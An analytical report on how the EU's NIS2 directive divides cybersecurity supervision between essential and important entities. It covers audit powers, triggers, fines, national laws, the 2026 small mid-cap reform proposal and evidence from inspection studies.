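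The fourth example is an electricity supplier with 120 staff, a turnover of €30 million and a balance sheet of €20 million. Energy is in Annex I, but the company is medium-sized, so it counts as an important entity, and the authority needs a sign of a possible breach before it can investigate. If the company is the only supplier on an island, the government can designate it as essential, and the authority can then audit it without such a sign.

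## What authorities may do to each tier under NIS2

An authority can inspect an essential entity's premises, order an audit, scan its systems and demand documents without any sign that the entity may be breaking the rules. It can do the same to an important entity only once it has such a sign. A few measures, from random checks to a temporary ban on the chief executive, apply only to essential entities.

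### Powers to check

The European Union listed the powers over essential entities in Article 32 of NIS2 and those over important entities in Article 33.

| Power | Essential entities | Important entities |
|---|---|---|
| When the authority may act | At any time | Only after a trigger |
| On-site inspections | Yes | Yes |
| Off-site supervision | Yes | Yes, *ex post* |
| Random checks | Yes | **Not listed** |
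| Regular security audits | Yes | **Not listed** |
| Targeted security audits | Yes | Yes |
| Ad hoc audits | Yes | **Not listed** |
| Security scans | Yes | Yes |
| Requests for information on security measures, including written policies | Yes | Yes, *ex post* |
| Access to data and documents needed for supervision | Yes | Yes |
| Requests for evidence that the company follows its policies, such as audit results | Yes | Yes |

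Member states must give their authorities at least the powers listed for each tier, and Article 5 lets them adopt stricter rules if these raise the level of cybersecurity. "Not listed" therefore means that EU law does not require the power, though national law may provide it.

Regular audits recur whatever the state of the company. A targeted audit must be based on a risk assessment, by the authority or the company itself, or on other information about risk. An ad hoc audit is a one-off, which Article 32 says may be justified by grounds such as a significant incident or an infringement. The lack of ad hoc audits in the lower tier matters little, because authorities can order a targeted audit after an incident instead. Targeted audits can't replace the random checks and regular audits that the lower tier also lacks, because those are meant to examine companies that nobody suspects.

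Article 33 uses the words "ex post" for only some of the powers it lists. It doesn't use them for security scans, for example, so an authority might argue that it can scan important entities at any time. That reading is hard to reconcile with recital 122, which describes the whole regime for these entities as "ex post only".

In both tiers, the company pays for a targeted audit by an independent body, unless the authority makes a justified exception. The company must also give the authority the results. Neither article has a cost rule for inspections, regular audits or audits by the authority's own staff, so national law determines who pays for those.

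This rule helps authorities that are short of inspectors, because they can have an outside firm do the audit at the company's expense. But an important entity that is the subject of a mistaken tip may have to pay for the audit that clears it, unless the authority makes an exception.

### The trigger

Under Article 33, an authority must act, "where necessary", when it has "evidence, indication or information" that an important entity "allegedly does not comply" with the directive. An auditor's report showing no record of a backup test in four years would be evidence. Customer passwords for sale on a criminal forum might be an indication, and a newspaper interview with a former technician might be information. Any of the three is enough, so the authority does not have to decide which it has.

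Article 17 of the first NIS Directive required evidence that a digital service provider "does not meet" its security and incident-reporting duties before authorities could act. Under NIS2, an allegation is enough, and it can concern any part of the directive. A food company's failure to register with the authority could presumably trigger supervision on its own.

An authority can now also follow up by visiting the company's premises, scanning its systems and ordering an audit, none of which the 2016 article mentioned.

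The phrase "when provided with" in Article 33 could suggest that an authority has to wait for somebody to come forward, but Recital 122 allows it to act on public information or on what it discovers in its other work. If inspectors auditing a hospital found that its waste contractor logged in to the hospital's network with a password shared by dozens of people, they could open an inquiry into the contractor even if nobody had complained. Recitals are not binding, but they guide the interpretation of EU law, and this one leaves a company little room to argue that the authority should have ignored what its inspectors found.

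The trigger in Article 33 is information about "an important entity", so a general suspicion about an industry is probably not enough. If a survey found that half of Europe's medium-sized electricity companies had never tested their backups, an authority would have good reason to worry about all of them but no information about any particular one. A newly discovered software flaw is a closer case, because an authority that knew a company was using the unpatched version would have something specific to act on.

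Incident reports are the most predictable source of evidence, because both tiers must file them. The final report must describe the incident in detail, including its likely root cause and the measures the company has taken. A company that gives a root cause such as "the attacker used an account without multi-factor authentication" comes close to admitting non-compliance.

This gives companies a reason to write vague reports or none at all. The EU tried to counter that with Article 23, under which the act of reporting must not increase a company's liability, and Article 32, under which failing to report a significant incident or giving grossly inaccurate information always counts as a serious infringement. The protection covers only the act of reporting, so if a report reveals that a company had no backups, the authority can still pursue the company for lacking them.

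Companies may also report near misses voluntarily. Under Article 30, a voluntary report must not lead to obligations that the company would not have had without it. It is unclear whether this prevents an authority from auditing an important entity because of such a report. The company could argue that it would not have had to undergo the audit if it had not reported. The authority could reply that the company already had a duty to cooperate with supervision. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an important entity not to report a near miss. An essential entity has less to lose by reporting, because the authority can audit it anyway.

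### Records and priorities

The relief from systematic documentation that recital 122 gives important entities is limited in practice. Article 21 requires both tiers to have policies on risk analysis and procedures for assessing whether their security measures work, and the management body must approve the measures and oversee their implementation. A company with 200 employees would struggle to do any of this without written records.

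An important entity does not have to maintain a file proving, measure by measure, that it follows its own policies. After a trigger, however, the authority can ask for that proof. A company that ran backup tests but kept no record of them would then have trouble showing that it had complied. Many important entities will probably keep the records anyway, particularly if customers or insurers also ask for them.

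Under Article 31, member states may let authorities set priorities by risk in both tiers. An authority with three inspectors and forty tips about important entities can then start with a chemical plant and leave a furniture website for later. It may not ignore important entities altogether, because Article 33 requires it to act where necessary.

### Enforcement

When an authority finds a breach, it must normally send the company its preliminary findings, allow reasonable time for a reply and give detailed reasons for its decision. It can skip the wait if that would hold up urgent action to prevent or respond to an incident. These rules apply to both tiers, and so do most of the measures that can follow. An authority can:

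- issue a warning;
- give binding instructions or order the company to end the breach, if necessary by a set date;
- order the company to carry out the recommendations of an audit;
- order it to inform customers about a significant threat and how they can protect themselves;
- order it to publish details of the breach;
- impose a fine in addition to any of these, or ask a court or other body to do so.

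NIS2 expressly allows authorities to instruct essential entities to take measures to prevent an incident, and to set deadlines for carrying them out and reporting back. This adds little in practice, since authorities can also order important entities to comply with Article 21 in a specified way and within a specified period.

By contrast, authorities can appoint a monitoring officer only for essential entities, the upper tier. The officer oversees how the entity meets its security and reporting duties for a fixed period. This suits a company that has failed to make improvements it promised, because the officer can check its progress from week to week.

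Suspensions and management bans also apply only to essential entities. The authority must first try milder measures and, if they fail, set a final deadline. If the company misses it, the authority can suspend a certification or authorisation for some or all of the company's services, or ask the responsible body or court to do so. It can also ask a court or other competent body to temporarily bar the chief executive or legal representative from managing the company. Both measures end as soon as the company does what the authority required, and neither applies to public administration.

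Under recital 133, authorities should use these measures only as a last resort because of their effect on companies and ultimately on users. Suspending a power company's licence, for example, could hurt the households the law is meant to protect. The management ban seems more likely to be used, since the company can keep operating under someone else.

Managers of important entities can also be liable for breaches, but EU law does not require a power to remove them from their posts.

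### Fines

The minimum ceilings for fines combine a fixed sum with a percentage of worldwide turnover, 2% for essential entities and 1.4% for important ones. The percentage overtakes the fixed sum at the same point in both tiers:

- Essential: €10 million ÷ 0.02 = €500 million
- Important: €7 million ÷ 0.014 = €500 million

| Worldwide turnover | Lowest permitted ceiling, essential | Lowest permitted ceiling, important |
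|---|---|---|
| €40 million | €10 million | €7 million |
| €120 million | €10 million | €7 million |
| €500 million | €10 million | €7 million |
| €2 billion | €40 million | €28 million |

For companies with annual turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is a fixed sum, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The actual fine must be proportionate. Authorities must consider, among other things, how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate, what damage it did and how well the company cooperated. They can fine a company for poor security even if no incident has occurred.

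The relevant turnover is that of the whole "undertaking", which in EU competition law can mean a group of companies. If a government disregards the rest of the group when classifying a medium-sized subsidiary, the subsidiary may therefore count as an important entity but still face a maximum fine based on the group's turnover.

### Two electricity companies

Suppose two electricity suppliers make nightly backups but have never tried to restore their systems from them. Company A has 400 staff, a turnover of €120 million and a balance sheet of €100 million. Company B has 180 staff and a turnover of €40 million. Their sector and size make A an essential entity and B an important one, assuming B's government has not designated it as essential.

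Article 21 requires backups and a way of assessing whether security measures work. It does not mention backup tests by name, but these requirements would give an authority a strong case that an electricity supplier of either size should know whether it can restore its systems.

Before an incident, the authority can write to A, state the purpose of its request and ask for the results of the last restoration test. It can also ask during a random check or a regular audit. If A has no results, the authority can send its preliminary findings, hear A's reply and order a test within, say, two months. If A ignores the order, the authority can appoint a monitoring officer or seek a fine, for which the ceiling must be at least €10 million (about 8% of A's turnover). A suspension or a management ban could follow if A also missed a final deadline. All of this depends on the authority choosing to check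 A, and it may not do so for years if it has put A in a low-risk category.

The authority cannot put the same question to B without a sign of a breach. It can publish advice on backups, but B may not read it. Although B is breaking the law as much as A is, the authority cannot find this out for itself. If a former technician at B emails the authority about the backups, the authority can then demand B's records, inspect its offices or order a targeted audit, for which B will probably have to pay. It can also order B to run a test by a set date. So the authority can give B, like A, an order before any incident, provided that someone who knows about the backups reports the problem.

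Suppose ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that attackers can demand payment for its release, locks the customer and billing systems of both companies. Their backups are incomplete, and neither company can send bills for three weeks. Both must file the same reports by the same deadlines.

The authority can order an ad hoc audit of A because of the incident alone. Before it can act against B, it needs information suggesting that B has breached the directive. An early warning that mentions only a malware attack may not be enough, but a final report describing three weeks of failed restoration almost certainly is. The authority can then inspect B, audit it, order it to fix its backups and seek a fine. The maximum fine must be at least €7 million, which is 17.5% of B's turnover and a larger share than A faces. Unless national law goes further than the directive, the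 authority cannot appoint a monitoring officer for B or suspend its licence or chief executive.

If B's backups had happened to work, B would have restored its systems within a day and reported a minor disruption. The report would have given no sign that B had never tested the backups.

### How much the split matters

The difference between the tiers is arguably small. Once there is a trigger, which may be as little as a single email, the authority can do nearly everything to B that it can do to A. Authorities will seldom need most of the measures reserved for essential entities. Being in the upper tier also does not guarantee an inspection, since most authorities made little use of their proactive powers under the first NIS Directive. If A's authority does the same, neither company will hear from it until after the ransomware attack.

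An authority's right to inspect without first having evidence of a problem matters more than how many powers it has over each tier. In the example, that right lets the authority discover the untested backups while there is still time to test them. A tip can lead to the same discovery at company B, but only a few people inside the company or at its IT contractor know about the problem, and they may fear losing their jobs or contracts if they report it.

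The difference between the tiers depends on the type of fault. Researchers, customers and journalists can sometimes see an unpatched server or a leaked database from outside, and the low threshold for acting then gives an authority nearly as much reach in the lower tier as in the upper one. The difference is substantial for faults that nobody outside the organisation can see, such as failing to test backups, rehearse the response to an attack or cancel former employees' accounts.

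Proactive supervision also lets an authority learn about companies that have not come to its attention. If it checked 50 randomly chosen essential entities and found that 20 had never tested their backups, it could estimate that about 40% of the tier had the same problem, give or take 14 percentage points, and then write to every essential entity. It cannot sample important entities this way, because it would need a sign of non-compliance at each one. The cases it knows about come from tips and incidents, which are a poor guide to the rest of the tier.

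These advantages exist only if authorities use their powers. If an authority never checks essential entities unprompted, its power to do so brings no benefit beyond any effect the possibility of a visit has on companies. The critic's objection therefore holds in countries where proactive supervision exists mainly on paper, but not where inspectors regularly ask questions.

The Commission expected that moving some companies from the upper tier to the lower would reduce the burden on both the companies and their supervisors, according to the reform proposal that the Council of the European Union received in January 2026. *EU cybersecurity package*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, puts the number of companies at about 22,500. Their security and reporting duties would stay the same, so any saving would have to come mainly from fewer checks and less paperwork. The Commission is forecasting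 the effects of its own reform, but the forecast is hard to reconcile with the view that the two regimes are practically identical.

Company A would fall into the new category, which covers companies with fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million. Its authority would then need a sign of a breach before it could ask about the backups.

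## National laws, first enforcement and the 2026 reform proposal

The country company A is in partly determines whether anyone checks its backups unprompted. German law allows the authority to check them but seldom requires it to. Belgian law requires regular assessments of essential entities, and Hungarian law requires entities in both tiers to be audited every two years. Some countries still had no NIS2 law in the second half of 2026. By then the Commission had proposed moving companies like A to the lower tier, although most authorities had hardly begun to use the distinction between the tiers.

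### Countries without a law

In January 2025, three months after the deadline, only six of the 27 member states had transposed NIS2, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. In July 2026 the Commission referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice. It asked for a lump sum, plus daily penalties until each country had fully transposed the directive. Governments rarely pay, because they usually pass the missing law during the proceedings and the Commission then withdraws the case.

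The Dutch Senate approved the country's NIS2 law on 7 July, with effect from 15 August. The law covers more than 8,000 organisations, according to Security Management's *Eerste Kamer stemt in met Cyberbeveiligingswet* (2026). Austria has also passed a law, which is due to take effect in autumn 2026, according to *Börse Express*, a note by the consultancy Certitude.

France is further behind. LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026) reports that the National Assembly passed a bill on 17 November 2026 by 464 votes to 64, but deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text. The bill would raise the number of organisations with stricter cybersecurity duties from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000, so ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, would have at least 30 times as many to supervise. It would also strengthen ANSSI's powers to check them. Attackers had recently targeted the agency itself.

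The Irish government expected to notify the Commission of a finished law by the end of 2026. In August, The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines for failing to adopt EU* (2026) reported that the delay could cost the state €2.8m plus daily fines. Spain had not published an expected date for notifying its own law when The Record covered the court cases in July.

These delays affect both kinds of supervision, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. Until France has a law implementing NIS2, a French furniture website that the directive would class as important has no duties under it. Even if a former employee sent ANSSI detailed evidence of the site's poor security, ANSSI could not open a NIS2 case.

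### Audits in Germany, Belgium and Hungary

Germany's law took effect on 6 December 2025, according to *Cybersecurity*, an article by Hessel and Schneider for the German technology site heise. The law rewrote the BSI Act, named after the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which supervises most of the companies covered. Under section 61 of the act, the BSI may order individual essential entities to have an independent body audit them, and it may ask for proof that they comply. The section sets no fixed interval for these checks, and the BSI chooses whom to check by criteria such as size and exposure to risk.

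Section 39 makes an exception for operators of "critical facilities", such as power plants and waterworks that generally serve at least 500,000 people. These operators must prove their compliance every three years, usually through an audit. They are a subset of the essential entities, so Germany in effect has three tiers.

For important entities, section 62 lets the BSI act when facts justify the assumption that the entity is not meeting its duties. This test seems stricter than the "evidence, indication or information" in NIS2. An anonymous email with no details might count as information under the directive but not as facts under section 62. But German courts may well treat the two tests as the same.

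Belgium's law of 26 April 2024 requires essential entities to undergo regular conformity assessments. An entity can have an accredited private body assess it against ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or against CyberFundamentals, a framework from the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium. It can instead ask the Centre to inspect it. Important entities may volunteer for an assessment, and the authority then presumes that they comply unless evidence shows otherwise. Those that don't volunteer face only reactive supervision.

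Hungary's 2024 cybersecurity act, as adopted, goes furthest. It requires companies in both tiers to commission and pay for an audit every two years by a private auditor on the national authority's register. The audits are required even when nobody suspects the company of anything, so they are effectively proactive supervision of important entities, although private firms carry them out. NIS2 permits this because member states may go beyond the directive's minimum.

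Luxembourg relies more on paperwork, through the routine submissions that ILR expects from essential entities.

| | Essential entities | Important entities | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Possible check at any time; proof every three years for operators of critical facilities | Only when facts suggest a breach | The BSI, or independent auditors |
| Belgium | Regular assessment | Voluntary assessment; otherwise only after a trigger | Accredited private bodies, or the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium |
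| Hungary | Audit every two years | Audit every two years | Registered private auditors |
| Luxembourg | Regular submission of documents | Documents after an incident or on request | The regulator |

The two electricity suppliers from the previous section would be supervised differently in each of these countries. In Germany, company A might run for ten years without anybody asking about its backups, unless it operates a critical facility. In Belgium, an assessor would check A's security regularly, but B's only if B volunteered. In Hungary, an auditor would visit both, and a competent auditor would ask each when it last restored its systems from a backup.

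B would therefore face closer routine scrutiny as an important entity in Hungary than A would as an ordinary essential entity in Germany. A company's tier under NIS2 determines the minimum powers an authority must have over it, but is a poor guide to how often anyone will check on it. Comparisons of "essential" and "important" companies across the EU will thus group together companies under very different regimes.

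Compulsory audits also reduce the number of staff an authority needs. The BSI has to find people to check companies or to decide which ones to send auditors to. The Hungarian authority has to keep a register of auditors and read their reports, which takes fewer people but makes it dependent on auditors whom the companies choose and pay. A company with 180 staff has to pay for an audit every other year even if its security is excellent. The EU wanted to spare important entities this burden when it split supervision.

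### How often an inspector could call

The interval between inspections depends on the number of companies, the number of inspectors and the time each inspection takes. For example, the German government estimated while preparing its law that it would cover about 8,250 essential entities and more than 21,000 important ones.

If an inspection takes one official 20 working days, including preparation, the visit, the report and the follow-up, an official who works 200 days a year can do ten. With 50 inspectors, the BSI could inspect 500 essential entities a year and would need 16.5 years to inspect all 8,250. The durations and staff numbers are illustrative assumptions, not figures from the BSI.

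| Inspectors | Inspections a year | Years to reach every essential entity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 41 |
| 50 | 500 | 16.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 275 | 2,750 | 3 |

The real intervals would be longer, because the same people would presumably also have to follow up tips and incident reports about the important entities. A fault such as untested backups could easily appear and disappear several times in 16 years.

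An authority can do better by inspecting riskier companies more often. If the 50 inspectors visited the riskiest tenth of essential entities every three years, those 825 companies would require 275 inspections a year. The remaining 225 inspections would cover the other 7,425 companies once every 33 years. Visits would then be so unlikely for most essential entities that they could reasonably ignore the prospect.

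Shorter checks make a bigger difference than more staff. If an official spent two days reading a company's latest backup test and risk analysis, the same 50 people could check 5,000 companies a year and reach the whole tier in about 20 months. The officials would miss faults that are hidden in the documents, but a company that has never tested its backups would have to admit it or lie. Luxembourg's system of regular submissions makes this kind of check possible, provided that the regulator's staff read the submissions.

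### The first Romanian fine

Romania's cybersecurity authority, DNSC, had begun procedures for its first fines by early September 2026, according to *Se scriu deja primele amenzi pentru firmele care nu respectă noile obligații* (Grosereanu, 2026). Romanian fines start at 1,000 lei (about €200) and can reach €10 million or a percentage of turnover, depending on the breach and the company's tier.

On 30 September DNSC announced Romania's first fine under its NIS2 legislation, 50,000 lei (roughly €10,000). WebFixer's *NIS2 pentru IMM-uri* (2026), a Romanian web agency's guide for small businesses, reports that the fined organisation was a public institution that had not registered with DNSC in time, and that no attack or data theft was involved.

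That is already more than under the first NIS Directive, for which the Commission knew of no penalties by 2020. Registration is also a sensible place to start, because an authority that tolerates gaps in its register risks repeating the earlier failure with digital services.

The fine shows little about either kind of supervision, though, because an authority can find a missing registration by comparing its register with a list of public bodies. This requires neither an inspection nor a tip, and it shows nothing about the institution's security. The case would have been more informative if DNSC had found a weakness through a random check or a former employee's email.

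Public information about other inspections, orders and fines under NIS2 is sparse. Authorities can send companies warnings and instructions privately, and NIS2 allows but does not require them to order a company to publish details of a breach. Outsiders may therefore be unable to distinguish an authority that has corrected faults at many companies from one that has done nothing. Many authorities have also had little time to act. In December 2026, the German law was a year old and the Dutch law less than four months old.

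Fines would be a poor measure of how well supervision works, even if authorities published all of them. A country might issue no fines because companies comply, because inspectors give them time to fix faults, or because it has no inspectors. For essential entities, more useful figures would be the number of unprompted checks and the share that found a serious fault. For important entities, they would be the number of tips and incident reports received and how many led to an investigation. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether essential entities comply better than important ones, or whether authorities learn of faults at important entities in time.

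### The new category of small mid-caps

On 20 January 2026, six weeks after the German law took effect, the Commission published COM(2026) 13, its proposal to amend NIS2. The proposal would introduce a category of "small mid-cap" companies, and those in highly critical sectors would generally be classed as important entities. Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business but have fewer than 750 staff. According to Hessel and Schneider, they must also have a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Freshfields puts the number of companies affected at about 22,500, an average of more than 800 per member state.

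Company A is one of them:

| | Company A | Limit for a small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 400 | Fewer than 750 |
| Turnover | €120 million | €150 million |
| Balance sheet | €100 million | €129 million |

It passes the staff test and both financial tests, though one financial test would be enough, so it would become an important entity. EU law would then require its maximum fine to be at least €7 million, down from at least €10 million. Company B is already an important entity and would remain one.

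A company could remain in the upper tier because the proposal leaves most other routes into it, such as government designation, unchanged. How many companies move will therefore depend on national decisions as well as the new limits.

Because a company needs to meet only one of the financial limits, some fairly large businesses would qualify. An independent electricity trader with 300 staff might buy and sell €2 billion of power a year but own so little that its balance sheet stays below €129 million. It is an essential entity today and would become an important one. The lowest maximum fine that national law could set for it would fall from €40 million to €28 million. Probably few companies fit this description, but the example shows that the limits are only loosely related to the damage a failure could do.

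The reform would also remove small domain name system providers from the directive. The provider with 12 staff in the earlier example would then have no NIS2 duties unless its government brought it back in. The Commission connected this change to its goal of cutting companies' administrative costs by 25%, and those of small and medium-sized companies by 35%. It did not explain in the proposal why a failure at such a provider would be less dangerous now than in 2022.

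Other changes, however, would expand the essential category. Providers of the EU's digital identity wallets, which people will use to prove who they are online, would be essential regardless of size. So would operators of infrastructure with both civilian and military uses, once governments have identified it. The directive would cover every operator of undersea data cables, including some now outside it. It would exclude electricity producers with a capacity of 1 megawatt or less, which would settle a dispute over whether a company's solar panels could bring it under the law.

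### Certificates in place of audits

The Commission also wants companies to be able to prove their security with a European certificate for their "cyber posture", roughly their overall state of security. If the certificate showed that a company met NIS2's security requirements, authorities could no longer subject the company to certain audits on the points the certificate covered.

In the proposal, those audits are the regular and targeted security audits of essential entities (Article 32(2)(b) of NIS2) and the targeted security audits of important entities (Article 33(2)(b)). Authorities could still inspect a certified company's premises, scan its systems and demand its documents. The company would remain responsible for complying with the directive.

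This limit would restrict supervision of important entities more than of essential ones. Suppose B had a certificate that covered backups, and a former technician told the authority that B had never tested them. The authority could send its own inspectors or demand the test results, but it could not order a targeted audit of the backups. It could still order an ad hoc audit of an essential entity, because the proposal does not change that power, but NIS2 does not list the power for important entities.

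A short-staffed authority would thus be unable to order an outside audit at the company's expense, even when it had a specific reason to doubt the certificate. Legislators could prevent this by letting authorities order a targeted audit of a certified company whenever new evidence contradicts the certificate.

There is a good argument for the general idea of one certificate that all national authorities accept. A company that operates in eight countries may have to prove the same things to eight authorities. A shared certificate would save work for the company and the authorities, and inspectors could spend their time on companies that nobody has examined. Belgian law already works on a similar principle.

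Certificates might also bring proactive checks to the lower tier. The proposal would let member states require both essential and important entities to obtain one. A government that did so would make every important entity undergo an outside assessment without any sign of a breach, much as Hungary does. The reform could therefore move A out of proactive supervision and still let its government restore most of that supervision by requiring a certificate.

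All this depends on a certification scheme that a separate proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act is supposed to enable. In its explanation of the package, the Commission described the implementation of the EU's existing certification framework as "stalled", so companies may have to wait a long time for a certificate that satisfies an inspector.

### A larger role for ENISA

ENISA now keeps a register of certain digital companies that operate across borders. Under the proposal, the register would cover every essential and important entity in the EU and list each one's internet address ranges and the countries where it provides services. Companies would have to report changes within two weeks. The register would help authorities find a foreign company's supervisor, which was one of the weak points of the 2016 regime, but it would also be valuable to attackers if stolen.

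ENISA would use the register to study which companies could cause problems in several countries at once. It would have 15 months from the reform's entry into force to complete a first analysis, and would update its report every year. Among other factors, it could consider whether many organisations depend on the same supplier, a risk that a national authority looking only at its own companies may underestimate.

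It could then recommend that national authorities set up joint examination teams for particular companies. If they asked, it could also take part in joint supervision or help them assess a company's security measures. For example, a team from three countries might examine a cloud provider's systems once, instead of each authority sending its own questions.

The proposal would not give ENISA the power to open an inspection itself, fine anyone or make the responsible authority follow its recommendation. A joint team would presumably also need a trigger before examining an important entity, because its members would be using their national powers. The proposal would therefore help authorities that want to cooperate and have too few specialists, but it would do little about an authority that makes no checks.

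Better information about ransomware might help reactive supervision more. Future rules on incident reports would require a company to state whether it had detected a ransomware attack, how the attackers got in and whether it had taken measures to limit the damage. The authority or the national response team could also ask whether the company had paid a ransom, how much and to whom. If an important entity reported that the attackers got in through an account without two-factor login, that could give the authority the sign of a breach of the directive that it needs to investigate.

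As a safeguard, the Commission wrote in the recitals that reporting this information should not lead to obligations the company would not otherwise have had. As with voluntary reports of near misses, it is unclear whether this safeguard would stop an authority from ordering an audit based on such a report. If it did, the reports would be much less useful as triggers for supervision.

### The arguments over the reform

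The strongest argument for the small mid-cap category is that it would let authorities inspect the remaining essential entities sooner. In the German example, if a quarter of essential entities moved to the lower tier, 50 inspectors could reach the rest in about 12 years instead of 16.5. Moving a company that the authority was never going to visit would do little harm to security and might spare the company some paperwork.

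This reasoning works best where proactive supervision amounts to occasional inspections. Where a country requires regular assessments or submissions from every essential entity, each company that moves to the lower tier avoids checks that would have happened. A Belgian company of A's size, for instance, would no longer need its regular assessment unless Belgium changed its own rules. In Hungary, the audits would continue in either tier. The EU amendment would therefore weaken security most in countries that require regular checks only for the upper tier.

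Some outside scrutiny would remain after the move. NIS2 makes companies responsible for the security of their supply chains, so many send their suppliers long questionnaires. Suppliers complain of answering the same questions in a different format for each customer, and the Commission plans guidelines to standardise the questionnaires. A hospital that buys electricity from A could still ask about A's backups, but A could refuse to answer or answer vaguely, and the hospital could not fine it.

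The Commission had little evidence on how the split between proactive and reactive supervision was working. The proposal refers readers to the documents accompanying the new Cybersecurity Act for an evaluation of the existing rules and an assessment of the reform's effects. Those documents cannot draw on much experience of supervision under NIS2, because so many national laws were new or missing in January 2026. The directive schedules its first general review for October 2027. Waiting for that review would have given authorities in Germany, for example, nearly two years to record what their unprompted checks found at companies of A's size.

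The Commission can argue against waiting for an evaluation because some problems were clear without one. According to The Record, officials have said that unclear provisions and the difficulty of complying contributed to the late national laws. That is a good reason to clarify which electricity producers the law covers, but it is less relevant to the supervision of a 400-person supplier whose status was never in doubt.

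Parliament and the Council must both approve the proposal (European Parliament, *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*, 2026). In July 2026, The Record still described the amendments as a Commission proposal. Once the amendments become law, member states will have 12 months to change their own legislation, so they will not have to apply the new category before the second half of 2027. Hessel and Schneider point out that companies get no relief until their national law changes.

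## What inspection studies and British experience show

The Commission had little evidence of what unprompted cybersecurity checks achieve when it proposed moving thousands of companies out of proactive supervision. There is better evidence from workplace safety and pollution control. Random safety inspections in California reduced injuries by about 9%. Extra random inspections of polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat achieved little, while visits to plants the regulator chose itself achieved considerably more. Britain kept the EU's 2016 cybersecurity regime for digital services after leaving the EU, and it now plans to supervise the riskiest of these services proactively.

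### When to act before harm

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, analysed when a society should regulate a dangerous activity in advance and when it should leave victims to sue afterwards. His analysis, which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, turns on four factors:

- how much the authority knows about the risks compared with the people who create them
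- whether those people could pay for all the harm they caused
- whether anyone would sue them for it
- what each system costs to run

Liability suits a chemical company that understands its process better than any official, because the company can choose its own precautions and pay if they fail. Regulation works better if the company would go bankrupt before compensating everyone, or if its victims would never discover what made them ill. Liability also tends to cost less to run, since courts deal only with accidents that have happened.

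Under NIS2, the close equivalent of escaping a lawsuit is that no sign of a breach reaches the authority. This is likely for faults such as untested backups. Running costs also matter under NIS2, because a proactive authority spends some of its time on companies that turn out to be secure.

A company's ability to pay matters less because an authority can order it to test its backups before anything goes wrong, and even a struggling company can usually afford a test. Ability to pay matters again if the authority learns of a breach only when an attack happens.

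In Shavell's comparison, a company's superior knowledge is a reason for the state to keep its distance, since the company knows best which precautions are worth taking. For supervision, it implies almost the opposite. Companies in both NIS2 tiers already choose measures to suit their own risks. The authority does not know whether they have taken those measures, and the obvious way to find out is to ask.

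Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, argued that a society generally does best to use liability and regulation together. Regulators have imperfect information, and people who cause harm may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay, so each system makes up for some of the other's failures. NIS2 similarly combines proactive and reactive supervision for essential entities. The analogy is loose, though, and doesn't establish how many proactive checks are worth their cost.

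Rare checks are a weak deterrent. Suppose a backup test costs a company €20,000 a year, and the fine for skipping it is €200,000. If the managers cared only about money and ignored the cost of an attack, they would run the test only if they expected at least a 10% chance of a fine each year. With the 50 inspectors in the earlier German example, about 6% of essential entities would get a visit each year (500 of 8,250). The expected fine would be about €12,000, so skipping the test would save money. The real deterrent is probably weaker, because authorities would often start with an order instead of a fine. The case for occasional visits therefore rests largely on the faults that inspectors find and get repaired.

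### Random inspections in California

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which makes their effect hard to measure. A factory with a poor safety record will probably still have more injuries after an inspection than a safe factory that nobody visited. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem because California's regulator had chosen some workplaces at random. The study compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected.

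Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The larger difference in costs suggests that the inspections prevented serious injuries in particular. If both figures cover the same injuries, the average cost of an injury was about 19% lower (0.74 ÷ 0.91 = 0.81), although a few very expensive claims can distort such an average. The researchers detected no effect on employment, wages, sales or companies' survival, but with 818 workplaces they could have missed a small one.

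Workers in both groups could presumably still complain to the regulator, so the inspected and uninspected workplaces differed in roughly the way that essential and important entities do under NIS2. If so, unprompted visits prevented injuries that complaints alone had not prevented.

The study may even understate the benefit of proactive supervision. Every eligible workplace could be randomly inspected, and some may have become safer in case an inspector came. The comparison leaves out any such improvement because it would have happened in both groups. Important entities don't have this incentive to prepare, because supervisors don't inspect them unprompted.

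### Extra inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which the researchers worked with an environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. These visits improved the plants' compliance with pollution standards only slightly.

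When the regulator decided for itself which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be the dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimated that these plants might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. In their simulations of other ways to assign visits, the regulator's own choices reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. That estimate is less certain than the result of the experiment because it depends on the assumptions in their model as well as on the data.

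Random visits may have helped more in California because the Gujarat visits came on top of existing ones. A recently inspected plant may have much less to learn from a visit than a company that has never been inspected. Most essential entities in Germany are probably closer to the never-inspected company. The two regulators may also have responded differently to the violations they found.

The Gujarat study is a good argument for targeting inspections, but a regulator can do that without waiting for a trigger. If it expects a plant to be dirty, it can visit before anyone complains. NIS2 lets authorities do the same with essential entities, but a general suspicion about an industry is probably not enough to justify inspecting an important entity.

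The study also lends little support to separating the tiers by size. The Gujarat regulator concentrated on plants where it expected violations, and size is a poor predictor of violations.

Targeting also depends on good information, and Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted. A cybersecurity authority may know even less about companies it has never checked. Inspecting some companies at random would help, and after several years the results might show which kinds of company most often had a particular fault.

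### Auditors whom companies pay

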